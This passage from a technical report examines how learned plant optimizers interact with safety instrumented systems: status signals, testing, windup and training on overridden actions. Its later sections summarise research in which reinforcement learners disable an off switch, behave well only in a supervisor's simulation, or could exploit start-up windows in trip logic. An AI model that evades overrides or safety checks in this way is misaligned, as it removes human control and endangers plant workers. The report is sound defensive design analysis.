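Engineers can also set up the DCS to disconnect ("shed") the optimizer whenever a SIF trips and takes over one of the optimizer's valves. The optimizer then doesn't have to interpret anything. But shedding that depends on a valve or instrument becoming unavailable won't react to a bypass, because all the valves still respond.

### Reading from the safety system without writing to it

Engineers can let the optimizer read status fairly freely while tightly restricting writes to the SIS, because a wrong value written there could disable the protection itself. If the optimizer reads a wrong value, it may choose poor setpoints, but the SIS can still step in.

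The NRC's 2009 guidance accepts two-way communication under strict conditions. A safety channel should receive outside messages only if they support its safety function, and no message may block or delay that function. One processor runs the safety logic and another handles communication. They exchange data through shared memory, where the safety processor has priority and never waits for a reply. An optimizer that reads status from such a system reads a copy, and too many requests would burden only the communications processor. The NRC's *Information Systems Important to Safety* (2016) adds that a failure in the equipment that displays bypasses should not be able to cause a bypass. These documents apply to nuclear plants, but the reasoning also applies to a refinery.

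For AI systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of the plant network so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to that network. They prefer one-way transfer when data has to cross into business networks.

With one-way transfer, the receiver can't ask for a lost message again. If the SIS reported only changes and the message "bypass removed" was lost, the optimizer would hold the wrong status until the next change, which might be months away. The NRC guidance avoids this problem for safety communications by requiring a fixed set of data at regular intervals, whether or not anything has changed. If the optimizer received status the same way, the next message would correct the error.

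The optimizer should also have its own read-only connection, with no access to the one that carries operators' bypass requests from the DCS.

How closely to integrate the SIS with the DCS is a separate choice. LePree, in *Today’s SIS*, describes two common arrangements. In an interfaced arrangement, the SIS and DCS come from different makers and exchange data through a gateway, with limits on the data's amount and detail. In an integrated arrangement, one maker supplies both systems. The safety hardware is still separate, but the systems share a data format and use no gateway. LePree's sources are mostly companies that sell integrated systems. Joe Scalia of Invensys, one of those companies, nevertheless warned of cases in which a computer worm or a former employee attacked a plant and the safety systems were "bypassed or turned off".

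Integration removes one place where a tag can go missing and makes detailed status easier to obtain, but tags can still go missing in the data server, the historian or the optimizer's own inputs. A gateway can handle this much data, since fifty SIFs with five items each come to only 250 values. A plant that is replacing its control system anyway has good reason to choose integration, but an optimizer's needs alone are a poor reason to replace a working SIS.

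### The minimum status

An optimizer needs five items for each SIF that can affect its valves or limits. The examples use the column's high-pressure SIF, and the times in them are invented.

| Item | Content | After a trip | During a maintenance override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Which SIF it is | High column pressure | High column pressure |
| State | Healthy, tripped, bypassed, degraded or unknown | Tripped | Bypassed |
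| Affected valves and pumps | What the SIF controls or would control | Feed, reactor heating, reactor outlet and steam stopped; cooling water fully open | The same equipment, now without this protection |
| Time | Start of the state and latest confirmation by the SIS | Began 14:02, confirmed 14:09 | Began 09:30, confirmed 14:09 |
| Expected end | When the state should end, if anyone knows | Unknown until reset | 17:30 |

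The status needs a separate "unknown" state, since otherwise a dead link will look like a healthy SIF or a tripped one. It also helps to use 1 for healthy and 0 for everything else in the simplest signals, for the same reason that safety switches keep their contacts closed in normal operation. An unmapped tag often reads 0, so the optimizer would treat the SIF as unavailable.

The SIS can supply the start time of a bypass, but the expected end time usually has to come from a work permit or bypass management software. If an expected end time of 17:30 passes with no new message, the SIF is still bypassed.

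Some plants also need to send the optimizer a sixth item, the current trip point. Mike Boudreaux of Emerson told LePree that makers of batch chemicals want trip points that change with the chemicals in use. If the optimizer at such a plant doesn't receive the current trip point, it will calculate its margin from the wrong one.

### Testing the whole path

Plants already run proof tests, which are periodic checks that a SIF still works. Technicians set an override, feed the sensor a false reading and watch how the SIS responds. Engineers can use the same occasion to check every hop to the optimizer. For the column's high-pressure SIF, the test could run as follows:

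1. Stop the optimizer from writing setpoints but let it keep reading. Write down the status that each system should show at every step.
2. Set the maintenance override on the SIF's pressure transmitter. Check the logic solver, gateway, DCS, data server and optimizer input in turn, and note when the change reaches each one. The optimizer should receive "bypassed" for this SIF and no change for any other.
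3. Feed the transmitter a signal above 1.35 bar. The SIS should register the high pressure without tripping, and the status should remain "bypassed".
4. Return the signal to 1.0 bar and disconnect the gateway. The optimizer's status should change to "unknown" within the agreed time. Remove the override with the key switch, then reconnect the gateway. The status should now be "healthy". If it is "bypassed", some system on the path has kept an old value.
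5. During a planned shutdown, raise the signal above 1.35 bar again and let the SIF trip. The optimizer should receive "tripped" and the correct list of valves. Return the signal to 1.0 bar and check that the status stays "tripped" until someone resets the SIF.

The last step also proves that the override is off. The San Onofre procedure had no such functional test, which is one reason the disconnected wires went unnoticed.

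Engineers have to repeat the test for every SIF, because one correct entry in the gateway's table doesn't show that the others are correct. They should also repeat it after any change to the gateway, the DCS tags or the optimizer's inputs. If technicians can only do step 2 with a wire jumper, every system on the path will show "healthy", and the plant should record that as a failed test.

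## What happens if the optimizer keeps working on a unit that has been shut down?

While a unit is shut down, a learned optimizer that receives no trip status can do little harm to that unit, because the SIS holds the valves whatever the optimizer requests. It can cause harm at the reset, when requests that have drifted for an hour suddenly take effect, and during the outage, in connected units that are still running and following its targets.

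### An hour without steam

Suppose the high-pressure SIF has just tripped the benchmark column. With the steam off and the cooling water fully open, the pressure falls from 1.35 bar to below its normal 1.0 bar. The simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz stops at this trip, so the next hour must be inferred from how such controllers operate. The numbers below are illustrative calculations, not simulation results.

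An optimizer that maximizes throughput normally stops adding steam when the pressure gets too high. If the pressure is low and the optimizer has no data to explain why, it calculates that there is spare capacity and requests more steam. In the benchmark, it would do this by raising the bottom-temperature setpoint. For simplicity, this example assumes an optimizer that requests steam directly and may add 1 percentage point every five minutes.

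The steam stays off, so the pressure doesn't respond. Predictive controllers have a standard way to deal with such a mismatch. They compare each measurement with the model's prediction, treat the difference as an unmeasured disturbance *d*, and add *d* to later predictions. In normal operation this corrects for things like warmer cooling water. Suppose the model is

predicted pressure = 1.00 + 0.01 × (steam request − 50) + *d*

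with pressure in bar and steam in percent, and suppose the pressure settles at 0.80 bar soon after the trip.

| Time since trip | Steam requested | Steam delivered | Prediction without *d* | Measured pressure | Disturbance *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bar | 1.00 bar | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 0% | 1.01 bar | 0.80 bar | −0.21 bar |
| 30 minutes | 56% | 0% | 1.06 bar | 0.80 bar | −0.26 bar |
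| 60 minutes | 62% | 0% | 1.12 bar | 0.80 bar | −0.32 bar |

Each extra point of requested steam makes the estimated disturbance 0.01 bar larger. The corrected prediction matches the measurement exactly at each step, so a check on prediction error would not reveal that the model has the cause wrong.

After an hour, the requested steam valve opening is 12 percentage points higher than before the trip. If someone resets the SIF and the valve opens to 62%, the pressure in a column with normal cooling will rise toward 1.12 bar. The optimizer's corrected prediction is still 0.80 bar, so it will not reduce the steam until new measurements have shrunk *d*. If it runs every five minutes, that takes at least one more five-minute cycle.

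In this example the column would stay well below its trip point of 1.35 bar. The extra 12 points could use up the 0.35 bar margin only if each point raised the pressure by about 0.029 bar, nearly three times the assumed effect. That could happen if the condenser, whose failure caused the first trip, had regained only part of its capacity. If the steam returns in one step, the pressure can also peak temporarily above its final value. A second trip is therefore possible, depending on the column and how people restart it.

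After a full shutdown, operators usually bring steam back by hand and give control to the automatic systems later, which removes most of this risk. The risk is greater when someone resets a short, partial trip within minutes, with the loops still in automatic and taking setpoints from the optimizer. A second trip would not only lose production but also add another shutdown and start-up. Process safety incidents are concentrated in these periods, according to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026).

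### Windup in the loops below

The regulatory loops can drift during a trip even if the plant has no optimizer. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers used PID control. The "I" stands for integral, the part of the controller that accumulates past error. In a loop without the derivative part, like those in the benchmark, the output is

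*u* = *b* + *K·e* + *I*

where *b* is the normal output, *K* the gain and *e* the current error. The integral term *I* grows at a rate of *K·e*/*T*, where *T* is the integral time. In normal operation this removes errors that the proportional term *K·e* would leave behind. If the valve can't respond, the error never goes away and *I* keeps growing. Engineers call this integral windup.

In the benchmark's reactor-heating loop, when the reactor is 5 K below its setpoint, the controller raises its output from 61% to 76% at once and then by about 2 percentage points a minute. If a safety instrumented function (SIF) stops the heating for an hour, the integral term adds 125 points.

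| Protection in the loop | Calculated output at reset | Effect once heating returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201% | The valve stays fully open long after the reactor has passed its setpoint |
| Integral stops when the output reaches 100% | 100% | The valve opens fully, then starts to close as the reactor warms |
| Output follows the heat actually delivered | 0% | The valve opens from zero, at first by about 2 points a minute |

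Without windup protection, the valve would still be fully open when the reactor reached its setpoint, because the calculated output would be 186%. If the reactor then stayed 5 K too hot, the integral term would take another 34 minutes to bring the output below 100%. The SIF for high reactor temperature would probably act before then.

Methods that limit this accumulation are called anti-windup. The simplest one stops the integral at the valve's limit, but it still lets the valve open fully at the reset.

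A better method uses the real position of the valve. The teaching notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* include field measurements of the valve or heater in their definition of anti-windup, and list actuators that have stopped responding among the situations it covers. In the version that Johansson teaches at KTH in Stockholm as tracking anti-reset windup, the integral term gets a correction:

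rate of change of *I* = *K·e*/*T* + (*u*(actual) − *u*)/*T*(track)

The correction moves the calculated output towards the actual one, and it is stronger when the tracking time *T*(track) is shorter. If the tracking time equals the integral time, the heating loop's output settles at 15% during the outage instead of climbing to 201%.

Output tracking goes further and makes the calculated output match the actual one. This allows a smooth return to automatic control, called bumpless transfer. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* explains that while a loop in the company's controllers is in manual, its output follows either the value an operator has set or a "tieback" value, a signal fed back from the equipment. When the loop returns to automatic, it starts from that value. If the loop has no integral term, the controller adjusts the bias *b*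 instead.

The column needs this protection more than the reactor does, because two of its loops wind up in directions that both raise the pressure. After the trip, the bottom of the column cools, so the bottom-temperature loop increases its steam demand. The pressure is below its setpoint, so the pressure loop reduces its cooling-water demand. The SIF overrides both, but if both loops reach their limits and someone resets the trip with the loops in automatic, the steam valve opens fully just as the cooling-water valve closes. Stopping the integrals at their limits doesn't prevent this, because those limits correspond to a fully open steam valve and a closed cooling-water valve. With output tracking, the steam valve starts closed and the cooling-water valve starts fully open.

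Tracking must use the flow or heat the plant actually received, because the control valve's position is misleading when the SIS has closed a separate shut-off valve.

The setpoint needs the same care as the valve. If the optimizer raised the bottom-temperature setpoint from 355 K to 365 K during the outage, a loop with perfect tracking will start gently but then drive the temperature toward 365 K. The optimizer's output therefore has to follow the measured temperature, or return to a safe starting value, before the loop accepts setpoints from it again.

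### Correcting the optimizer's estimate

A predictive controller has to correct more than an integral term. It uses past measurements and inputs to estimate the state of the whole process, including quantities that no instrument measures, such as the composition on each tray. If it uses the inputs it requested instead of the inputs actually applied, a trip makes the estimate wrong.

MathWorks' *Multiple MPC Controllers*, part of the manual for a widely used control-design program, tells engineers to supply the inputs the plant actually received in the previous interval. If an input changed partway through, they can supply its average. For example, if the column's steam ran at 50% for two minutes of a five-minute interval and was off for the other three, they would supply 20%.

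In *How can I Switch between PID and MPC*, a MathWorks forum user described building a system in which a PID loop could take over from a predictive controller. After the switch, the predictive controller received measurements that didn't correspond to its own signals, and its estimate became so wrong that the user couldn't switch back. The advice was to feed the predictive controller the inputs that the PID loop was applying.

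Wibowo and Saad, in *Steady-state bumpless transfer MPC using external feedback of manipulated variables*, tested the same remedy on a laboratory pilot plant for gases. They found that it improved the controller's estimates and made switching between modes smooth. The mode changes were planned and were not trips, but the estimator's problem is the same because something other than the controller determines the input in both cases.

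The remedy also works only if the controller keeps reading plant signals while it is not in control. In MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer*, the predictive controller monitors all known plant signals even when a person is operating the valve. If engineers stop the software during an outage, it restarts with an hour-old estimate.

Feeding the true steam flow back to the column's optimizer would stop the drift. If the optimizer can move only 1 point per cycle from the actual value of 0%, it would request 1% every cycle and never reach 62%. It would also no longer attribute the low pressure to a disturbance, because low pressure is expected in a column without steam.

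But even when the optimizer estimates the current state correctly, its forecast is wrong, because its model still predicts that the next request for steam will take effect. At 14:00 it plans for steam to return over the next hour and sets other targets to match, and at 14:05 it makes the same plan again. To forecast correctly, it needs to be told that the steam will stay off until someone resets the SIF.

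### Experiments with predictive control

Albalawi, Wu and colleagues (2017), in a group led by the chemical engineer Panagiotis Christofides at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this forecasting problem in simulation in *Accounting for Safety System Activation within Economic Model Predictive Control*. They point out that earlier designs assumed the process model would stay the same throughout the forecast. A safety system breaks this assumption because it changes how the process behaves and may remove an input. Their example of a lost input is a safety valve in series with a control valve, the same arrangement as an SIS shut-off valve on a steam line. A controller that doesn't allow for these changes may take actions that are worse for both profit and safety.

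Their controller includes the conditions under which the safety system acts. If its forecast reaches one of those conditions, it uses a different model from that point on, so it can plan for a trip before one happens. However, it may predict a trip that never comes, or a disturbance may cause one it didn't predict. Albalawi and colleagues examined both errors. The controller still needs a status signal to determine which model applies now.

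Without extra constraints, including the safety system in an economic controller's model could make the controller's choices worse. It could find that a brief activation costs less than cutting production, and plan for one. Albalawi and colleagues investigated constraints that push the controller to avoid activation when its forecast gets close to triggering the safety system.

Wu and Christofides (2021), in *Process Operational Safety and Cybersecurity*, study methyl isocyanate, the toxic chemical that escaped at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Its reaction with water releases heat, which speeds up the reaction, so the temperature in a stirred tank can rise uncontrollably. They divide the possible combinations of concentration and temperature into stable, unsafe and thermal runaway regions, and test a predictive controller under a small and a large disturbance. When a large change in the feed activates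 the safety system, the controller switches to an action designed for that situation instead of continuing its normal calculation.

Their second case study is a flash drum, a vessel in which a hot, pressurized liquid separates into vapour and liquid. A relief valve protects the drum from high pressure. *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems* (2018) reports that a PI loop worked better when its tuning changed with the state of the safety system than when it stayed fixed. For the loop that controls the drum's temperature, Wu and Christofides fit one model of the drum with the relief valve closed and another with it open, and tune the loop for each. This method needs only a signal that shows whether the relief valve is open, not a predictive controller.

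Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, a thesis from the same group, gives full figures for a similar drum. It normally runs at 25 °C and 10 bar with 87.6 kW of heating. The relief valve opens at 10.5 bar and closes again at 9 bar, and the drum can withstand 12 bar. The predictive controller can adjust only the heating. It also calculates a "Safeness Index", which is zero in normal operation and rises with temperature and pressure:

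*S* = 1000 × (temperature rise / 25)² + 3000 × (pressure rise / 10)²

Only increases count. At 10.5 bar and normal temperature, *S* is 7.5. Garcia set the controller's threshold at 6, or about 10.45 bar, to leave room for overshoot. The threshold is a soft constraint, so the controller can exceed it but incurs a penalty.

Garcia then simulated a fault in which the valve that lets vapour out of the drum closes partway from its normal 50%.

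| Vapour valve closes to | Controller's response | Relief valve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Reduces heating | Stays closed | *S* settles below 6, with the drum away from its original state |
| 35% | Cuts heating to zero | Stays closed | *S* exceeds 6 for a few seconds, then falls |
| 10% | Cuts heating to zero | Opens | Pressure drops quickly, and the drum returns to normal after the relief valve closes |

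The 10% case is some evidence that a controller can recover without a status signal. Garcia's controller used a single linear model, fitted to normal operation, even while the relief valve was open, and it still brought the drum back to normal afterwards. However, it recalculated every half second and predicted only five seconds ahead, so its errors had little time to build up. An optimizer that runs every five minutes recalculates 600 times less often. Garcia didn't run the same fault with a controller that changed models, so the test doesn't show how much a status signal would have helped.

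The drum's recovery depended on the relief valve, which lets material out but leaves the heater under the controller's command. Pressure opens the valve mechanically, and the valve closes without a reset once the pressure has fallen far enough. A SIF would instead turn the heater off and keep it off until someone reset the trip. A controller with the wrong model can correct its mistakes after a relief valve opens, as long as the heater works, but after a trip its corrections have no effect and accumulate. Albalawi and colleagues modelled both kinds of safety action, but Garcia's detailed figures apply only to the relief valve.

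### Controllers that learned their model or policy

Most of these controllers have an explicit model that an engineer can replace. To represent the tripped column, the engineer can set the steam to zero in the equations and leave the rest unchanged. This is harder with a learned optimizer.

Wu and Christofides also built predictive controllers whose process model is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to data that change over time. *Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control, Operational Safety and Cybersecurity* (Wu, 2020) develops the method at length. The training data come from simulated runs that start at many points across the normal operating region and apply a range of inputs. The inputs always reach the process in these runs, so the network has no examples of a steam valve that does not respond to requests. Engineers could fix the network's steam input at zero during a trip,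 but the prediction would be trustworthy only if the training data included a column without steam. Otherwise they would have to train a second network on simulated trips.

A reinforcement-learning policy may have no separate process model to replace, and the measurements after a trip may be unlike anything in its training data. Engineers would have to either add the trip status to its inputs and include trips in its training, or block its output with other software. Training on actions that the SIS has overridden creates further problems.

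The form of the policy's output also affects the restart. If the policy outputs changes to a setpoint, such as "raise by 1", the changes add up during the outage, as in the steam example. If it outputs the setpoint itself and has no memory, nothing accumulates, and an hour's outage is no worse than a ten-minute one with the same measurements. But the policy still calculates the setpoint at the reset from measurements of a cold column at low pressure, so it may set the heat to maximum.

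Some trips are easy for any of these optimizers to detect. When the column's high-pressure SIF stops the feed, a flow meter reads zero within seconds, so a simple rule could suspend the optimizer whenever the feed is below a minimum. This rule won't detect a trip that stops one valve and leaves the rest of the plant running.

### Units that are still running

When a trip shuts down only part of the plant, the optimizer's requests to the running units still take effect. It may keep calculating targets for the whole plant as if every unit were available.

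The benchmark's trip on high reactor temperature is of this kind, because the column keeps running. The reactor cools and the reaction slows, so the liquid going to the column contains more unreacted isopropanol and less acetone. An optimizer whose model assumes a hot reactor would keep setting the column's temperatures for the old mixture. The column would follow these targets but make off-specification product.

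An optimizer that keeps working on a shut-down unit can affect other units that share a supply with it, even if no pipe connects them. Suppose a boiler supplies 40 tonnes of steam an hour, and the optimizer allots 15 tonnes to column A and 25 to columns B and C. If a SIF shuts off the steam to A, the optimizer may keep reserving 15 tonnes for it and limit B and C to 25, even though the boiler could supply them with more. The plant loses production, but this error isn't dangerous.

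Liquid that has nowhere to go is a bigger hazard. Suppose an upstream unit sends 10 cubic metres an hour to a tank that feeds column A, and the tank has room for another 20. With A shut down, the tank fills in two hours. If the optimizer raises throughput by a tenth because A's pressure is low, the tank fills in about 1 hour 50 minutes, and its high-level SIF then has to act.

Faults can also reappear downstream in a different form. In an ammonia plant, a shift reactor converts most of the carbon monoxide in a gas stream, and a methanator later removes the last traces in a reaction that releases heat. In Wu and Christofides's simulation, the feed to the shift reactor cooled from 380 °C to 280 °C within five minutes. The colder reactor let more carbon monoxide through, and the heat from removing it raised the methanator's outlet temperature by 60 °C. In Garcia's simulation of the same process,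 the shift catalyst lost 90% of its activity over five minutes, and the methanator's outlet temperature rose by more than 80 °C.

Neither simulation includes a trip, but a SIF that shut off a heater ahead of the shift reactor could cool the reactor's feed in the same way. An optimizer that still modeled the shift reactor as working would predict almost no carbon monoxide at the methanator, and might keep the methanator's inlet too hot for the incoming gas. The methanator's controller needs the status of the SIF on the other unit, because the methanator has no tripped valve and the tracking signals on its own loops would show nothing unusual.

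*On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems for Networked Chemical Processes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller designed for this situation. The simulated plant has a stirred reactor and a flash drum under distributed predictive control, which splits the control problem among several cooperating controllers. A feed disturbance sends the reactor towards thermal runaway and activates its safety system. The controllers change their process model when they predict the activation, and Zhang and colleagues set up a comparison with controllers that don't. The abstract gives no figures for the difference, so it is better evidence of how the test was designed than of any particular benefit.

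All the evidence on trips and relief valves here comes from simulations. No reported plant case of a learned optimizer that kept working through a trip has turned up, although a dedicated search of incident records might find one. Such cases would be easy to miss, because if a plant tripped again soon after a restart, the record would probably show a second high-pressure trip, but it wouldn't show whether the optimizer had contributed unless someone had also saved its requests.

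## What does a learning system conclude when its actions are overridden?

A learned optimizer can learn the wrong lesson from a trip, because its training data may pair the action it requested with the results of the action the safety system took instead. This can happen whenever the training data include trips, whether the data come from a simulator, the plant's history or the optimizer's own time in service. A policy that stays fixed after installation doesn't learn from a trip when it happens, but engineers may use the logs to train the next version.

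Reinforcement learning usually stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The reward is a score for the step, such as revenue minus the cost of steam. When a SIF acts, the stored action can be either the requested one or the executed one.

Suppose the optimizer requests 62% steam but the SIF cuts the steam to zero, so the column's pressure falls. If the record contains 62%, a process model trained on it wrongly learns that opening the steam valve lowers the pressure. If the record contains 0%, the model learns the correct physics, but a policy trained on the same record gets no evidence of what happened after it requested 62%.

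The process model therefore needs the executed action, and a policy that should learn to avoid trips needs the requested one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that stores both in this way and loses reward in proportion to the difference between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic, which estimates future reward, on the executed action as well as the requested one. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), on-policy algorithms have to store the requested action because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. Off-policy algorithms can store either because they can also learn from actions that something else chose.

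### How the score for a trip changes the policy

Suppose that in each period an optimizer can either hold a unit back, which earns 7, or push it, which earns 10 but trips the unit one time in five.

| How the data treat a trip | Average for pushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| It costs 100 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | Hold back |
| The shut-down unit earns 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | Push |
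| Someone has deleted it as abnormal | 10 | Push |

The plant is the same in every row. The two choices break even when a trip costs 5.

The second row also assumes the unit is running again in the next period. If each trip adds one further period at zero, five pushes earn 40 over six periods, or 6.7 per period, and holding back earns more. The learner needs no separate penalty in that case, provided it attributes the lost time to the push. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes one way to do this for learners that hand control to a recovery policy when they are in danger. It treats the intervention as a single long step, so the value before it depends on the discounted value after it. For example, a unit that earns 7 per five-minute step, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, is worth 7/0.01 = 700. If it earns nothing during the step that trips it and the next 12 steps, its value before the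 trip is 0.99¹³ × 700, or about 614. The trip loses 86 in production alone.

A reward made up only of penalties can favor a trip. If it penalized only steam use, a shut-down column would get a perfect score. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, guarded against a similar problem in a pendulum task that ended as soon as the pendulum tilted too far. They added 5 to the reward at every step, because a learner with mostly negative rewards might learn to end the run as quickly as possible.

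In *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for reinforcement learning, by contrast, the run continues after a violation, and the learner loses reward in proportion to how far the process is over the limit. A real SIF would have shut the unit down. A policy trained this way could learn that a brief excursion past the trip point is worth the lost reward, and it would have no experience of the outage that would follow in a real plant.

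### Deleting trips from the training data

In the example, only pushing causes trips, so deleting trips from the plant history used for training removes pushing's failures and keeps all its successes. People who prepare this data have a sensible reason to delete trips, since hours of shutdown contain little information about normal operation.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves a related result for a learner that chooses between two options twice. The learner first tries the worse option, earns a reward of zero and shifts towards the better one. If the log is held fixed, giving that zero less weight appears to improve the final model. But if the learner actually trains with less weight on the zero, it shifts less towards the better option and ends up worse. The proof shows that this reversal can happen, but not how common it is in industrial data.

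A better method is to keep the requests that led to the trip, attach the trip's full cost to them, and remove or merge only the shutdown hours. Engineers have to decide how many earlier requests to include. In the earlier example of a tank that fills in two hours after a downstream unit stops, an optimizer that runs every five minutes makes 24 decisions before the high-level SIF acts.

Credit can also go to the wrong action when an episode ends well. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) deals with robots that people correct during a task. If the task succeeds after a correction, crediting every step would reinforce the mistakes that made the correction necessary, so the paper credits the outcome only to the robot's steps after the intervention. A plant has the same problem if operators restart a tripped column and the shift still meets its production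 target. But this method alone would give the push before the trip no score, which is little better than deleting it.

Spurious trips need separate treatment, because the optimizer's request didn't cause them. If a failed transmitter trips the unit once in ten periods of holding back, and that period counts as −100 instead of 7, the average for holding back falls from 7 to −3.7. With enough data, spurious trips would affect both options equally, but a plant may have only a few trips. The training data should therefore include the cause of each trip, as engineers later establish it.

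### A decision process with overrides

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment executes whatever action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. They define a modified-action Markov decision process as

(*S*, *A*, *P*ₛ, *P*ₐ, *R*, *γ*)

Here *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *P*ₛ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that executed action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The new element, *P*ₐ(*a* | *π*, *s*), is the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* under policy *π*. Without overrides, *P*ₐ is the policy's probability of choosing *a*. After a steam trip, *P*ₐ gives zero steam a probability of 1 whatever the policy requests. Langlois and Everitt call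 *π* the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy, which correspond to requested and executed actions respectively.

A latched trip fits this model only if the state includes the latch. At 1.0 bar the steam valve may respond normally or not at all, depending on the latch, so pressure alone doesn't determine *P*ₐ. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the model's diagram to make clear that the policy can use the state but not the result of the current override. An optimizer can therefore be told about an existing trip before it acts.

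Many algorithms learn a table *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward they expect after action *a* in state *s*. They move each entry towards

*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

and differ in which next action *a*′ they use. In Langlois and Everitt's versions, the *a* in the record is the executed action.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value, even if an override would block it | Ignores them |
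| Virtual Sarsa | One the policy would request | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually executed | Accounts for later overrides but not the current one |
| Evolution strategies | None; they compare the total rewards of whole policies | Account for all of them |

Q-learning's solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, because *P*ₐ doesn't appear in the equations that define that solution. Q-learning therefore values a column at 1.35 bar as if the optimizer could keep the steam on.

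In the example of pushing and holding back, suppose the SIF replaces a push with a shutdown within the same period. The record then contains a shutdown with a penalty of 100. Q-learning lowers its value for shutting down, while its value for pushing is based only on the successful pushes and stays at 10. Recording only the executed action therefore has the same effect here as deleting the trips.

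The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. An override can prevent this. If the SIF always closes the steam valve at 1.35 bar, no record will show an open valve at that pressure. A table keeps its initial value for that combination, and a neural network extrapolates from other states. In addition, the equations for empirical Sarsa may have no solution.

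### Which learners avoid the override?

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward. The learner chooses between a simulation and the real task, and the environment reverses this choice 10% of the time. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In the real task, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the policy. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy.

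| Algorithm | Choice | Action in simulation | Action in real task | Reward if the choice stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real task | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa repeatedly triggered the supervisor and never adjusted. Empirical Sarsa avoided the place where the supervisor intervenes. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only in the supervisor's simulation.

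The same division appeared in two grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes later actions partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides therefore leaves the off switch alone but also does not protect its own ability to act.

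A plant optimizer that ignores trips has no reason to work around the SIS, but also no reason to stop causing trips. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable in their supervisor task because the repeated failures expose the flawed reward. In a plant, each such failure would cause a shutdown, and safety would depend on the SIF working.

An optimizer that accounts for trips can avoid them by keeping the pressure lower, which is what engineers want. It could also steer towards states in which the SIF doesn't act. For example, a hypothetical optimizer that could stop and start a pump might learn to run it at low flow during the 30 or 40 seconds when start-up logic suspends the low-flow SIF. Langlois and Everitt's formal definition of an "adversarial state incentive" covers both behaviours, since in each the policy changes the state to avoid an override. Langlois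 and Everitt also cite an experiment in which a learner found inputs that defeated a learned filter. A SIF that compares a pressure with a fixed number is harder to defeat, provided the optimizer can't influence the sensor or the trip point.

Engineers can influence whether an optimizer learns to ignore trips or avoid them by choosing what data to record. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the whisky task recorded the requested action instead of the modified one, Q-learning would treat the override as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky. This works when the override depends only on the state and the requested action, as it does for a SIF. The same algorithm would then assign pushing a value of −12 instead of 10. It makes sense for a plant to record requested actions, so that the optimizer learns to avoid trips, and to prevent it from changing trip points, bypasses and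 the start-up logic of SIFs.

### Experiments with filters and penalties

Robotics researchers have directly tested how overrides affect learning. They use software, variously called a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance, that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Unlike a SIF, this software often makes only a small correction and returns control at the next step.

In an early large comparison, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with different kinds of run-time assurance. Some agents were penalized when the assurance intervened, some were not, and for others the training record contained the corrected action. In one set of results on two-dimensional spacecraft docking, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 92% of the time with the assurance on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, penalized agents succeeded about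 90% of the time whether the assurance was on or off. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents sometimes come to depend on the assurance, and that penalties make this less likely.

The size of the penalty also matters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that lay partly outside its permitted area, while a filter corrected unsafe commands. They penalized each correction by subtracting its squared size, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The maximum score was 250.

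| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the scores for weights 0.1 and 10 are almost the same, so those tests alone would not have revealed the dependence on the filter. Even the heavily penalized drones sometimes broke the limits when the filter was off. An optimizer is in a similar position when a SIF is bypassed, although a SIF should act far less often than this filter did.

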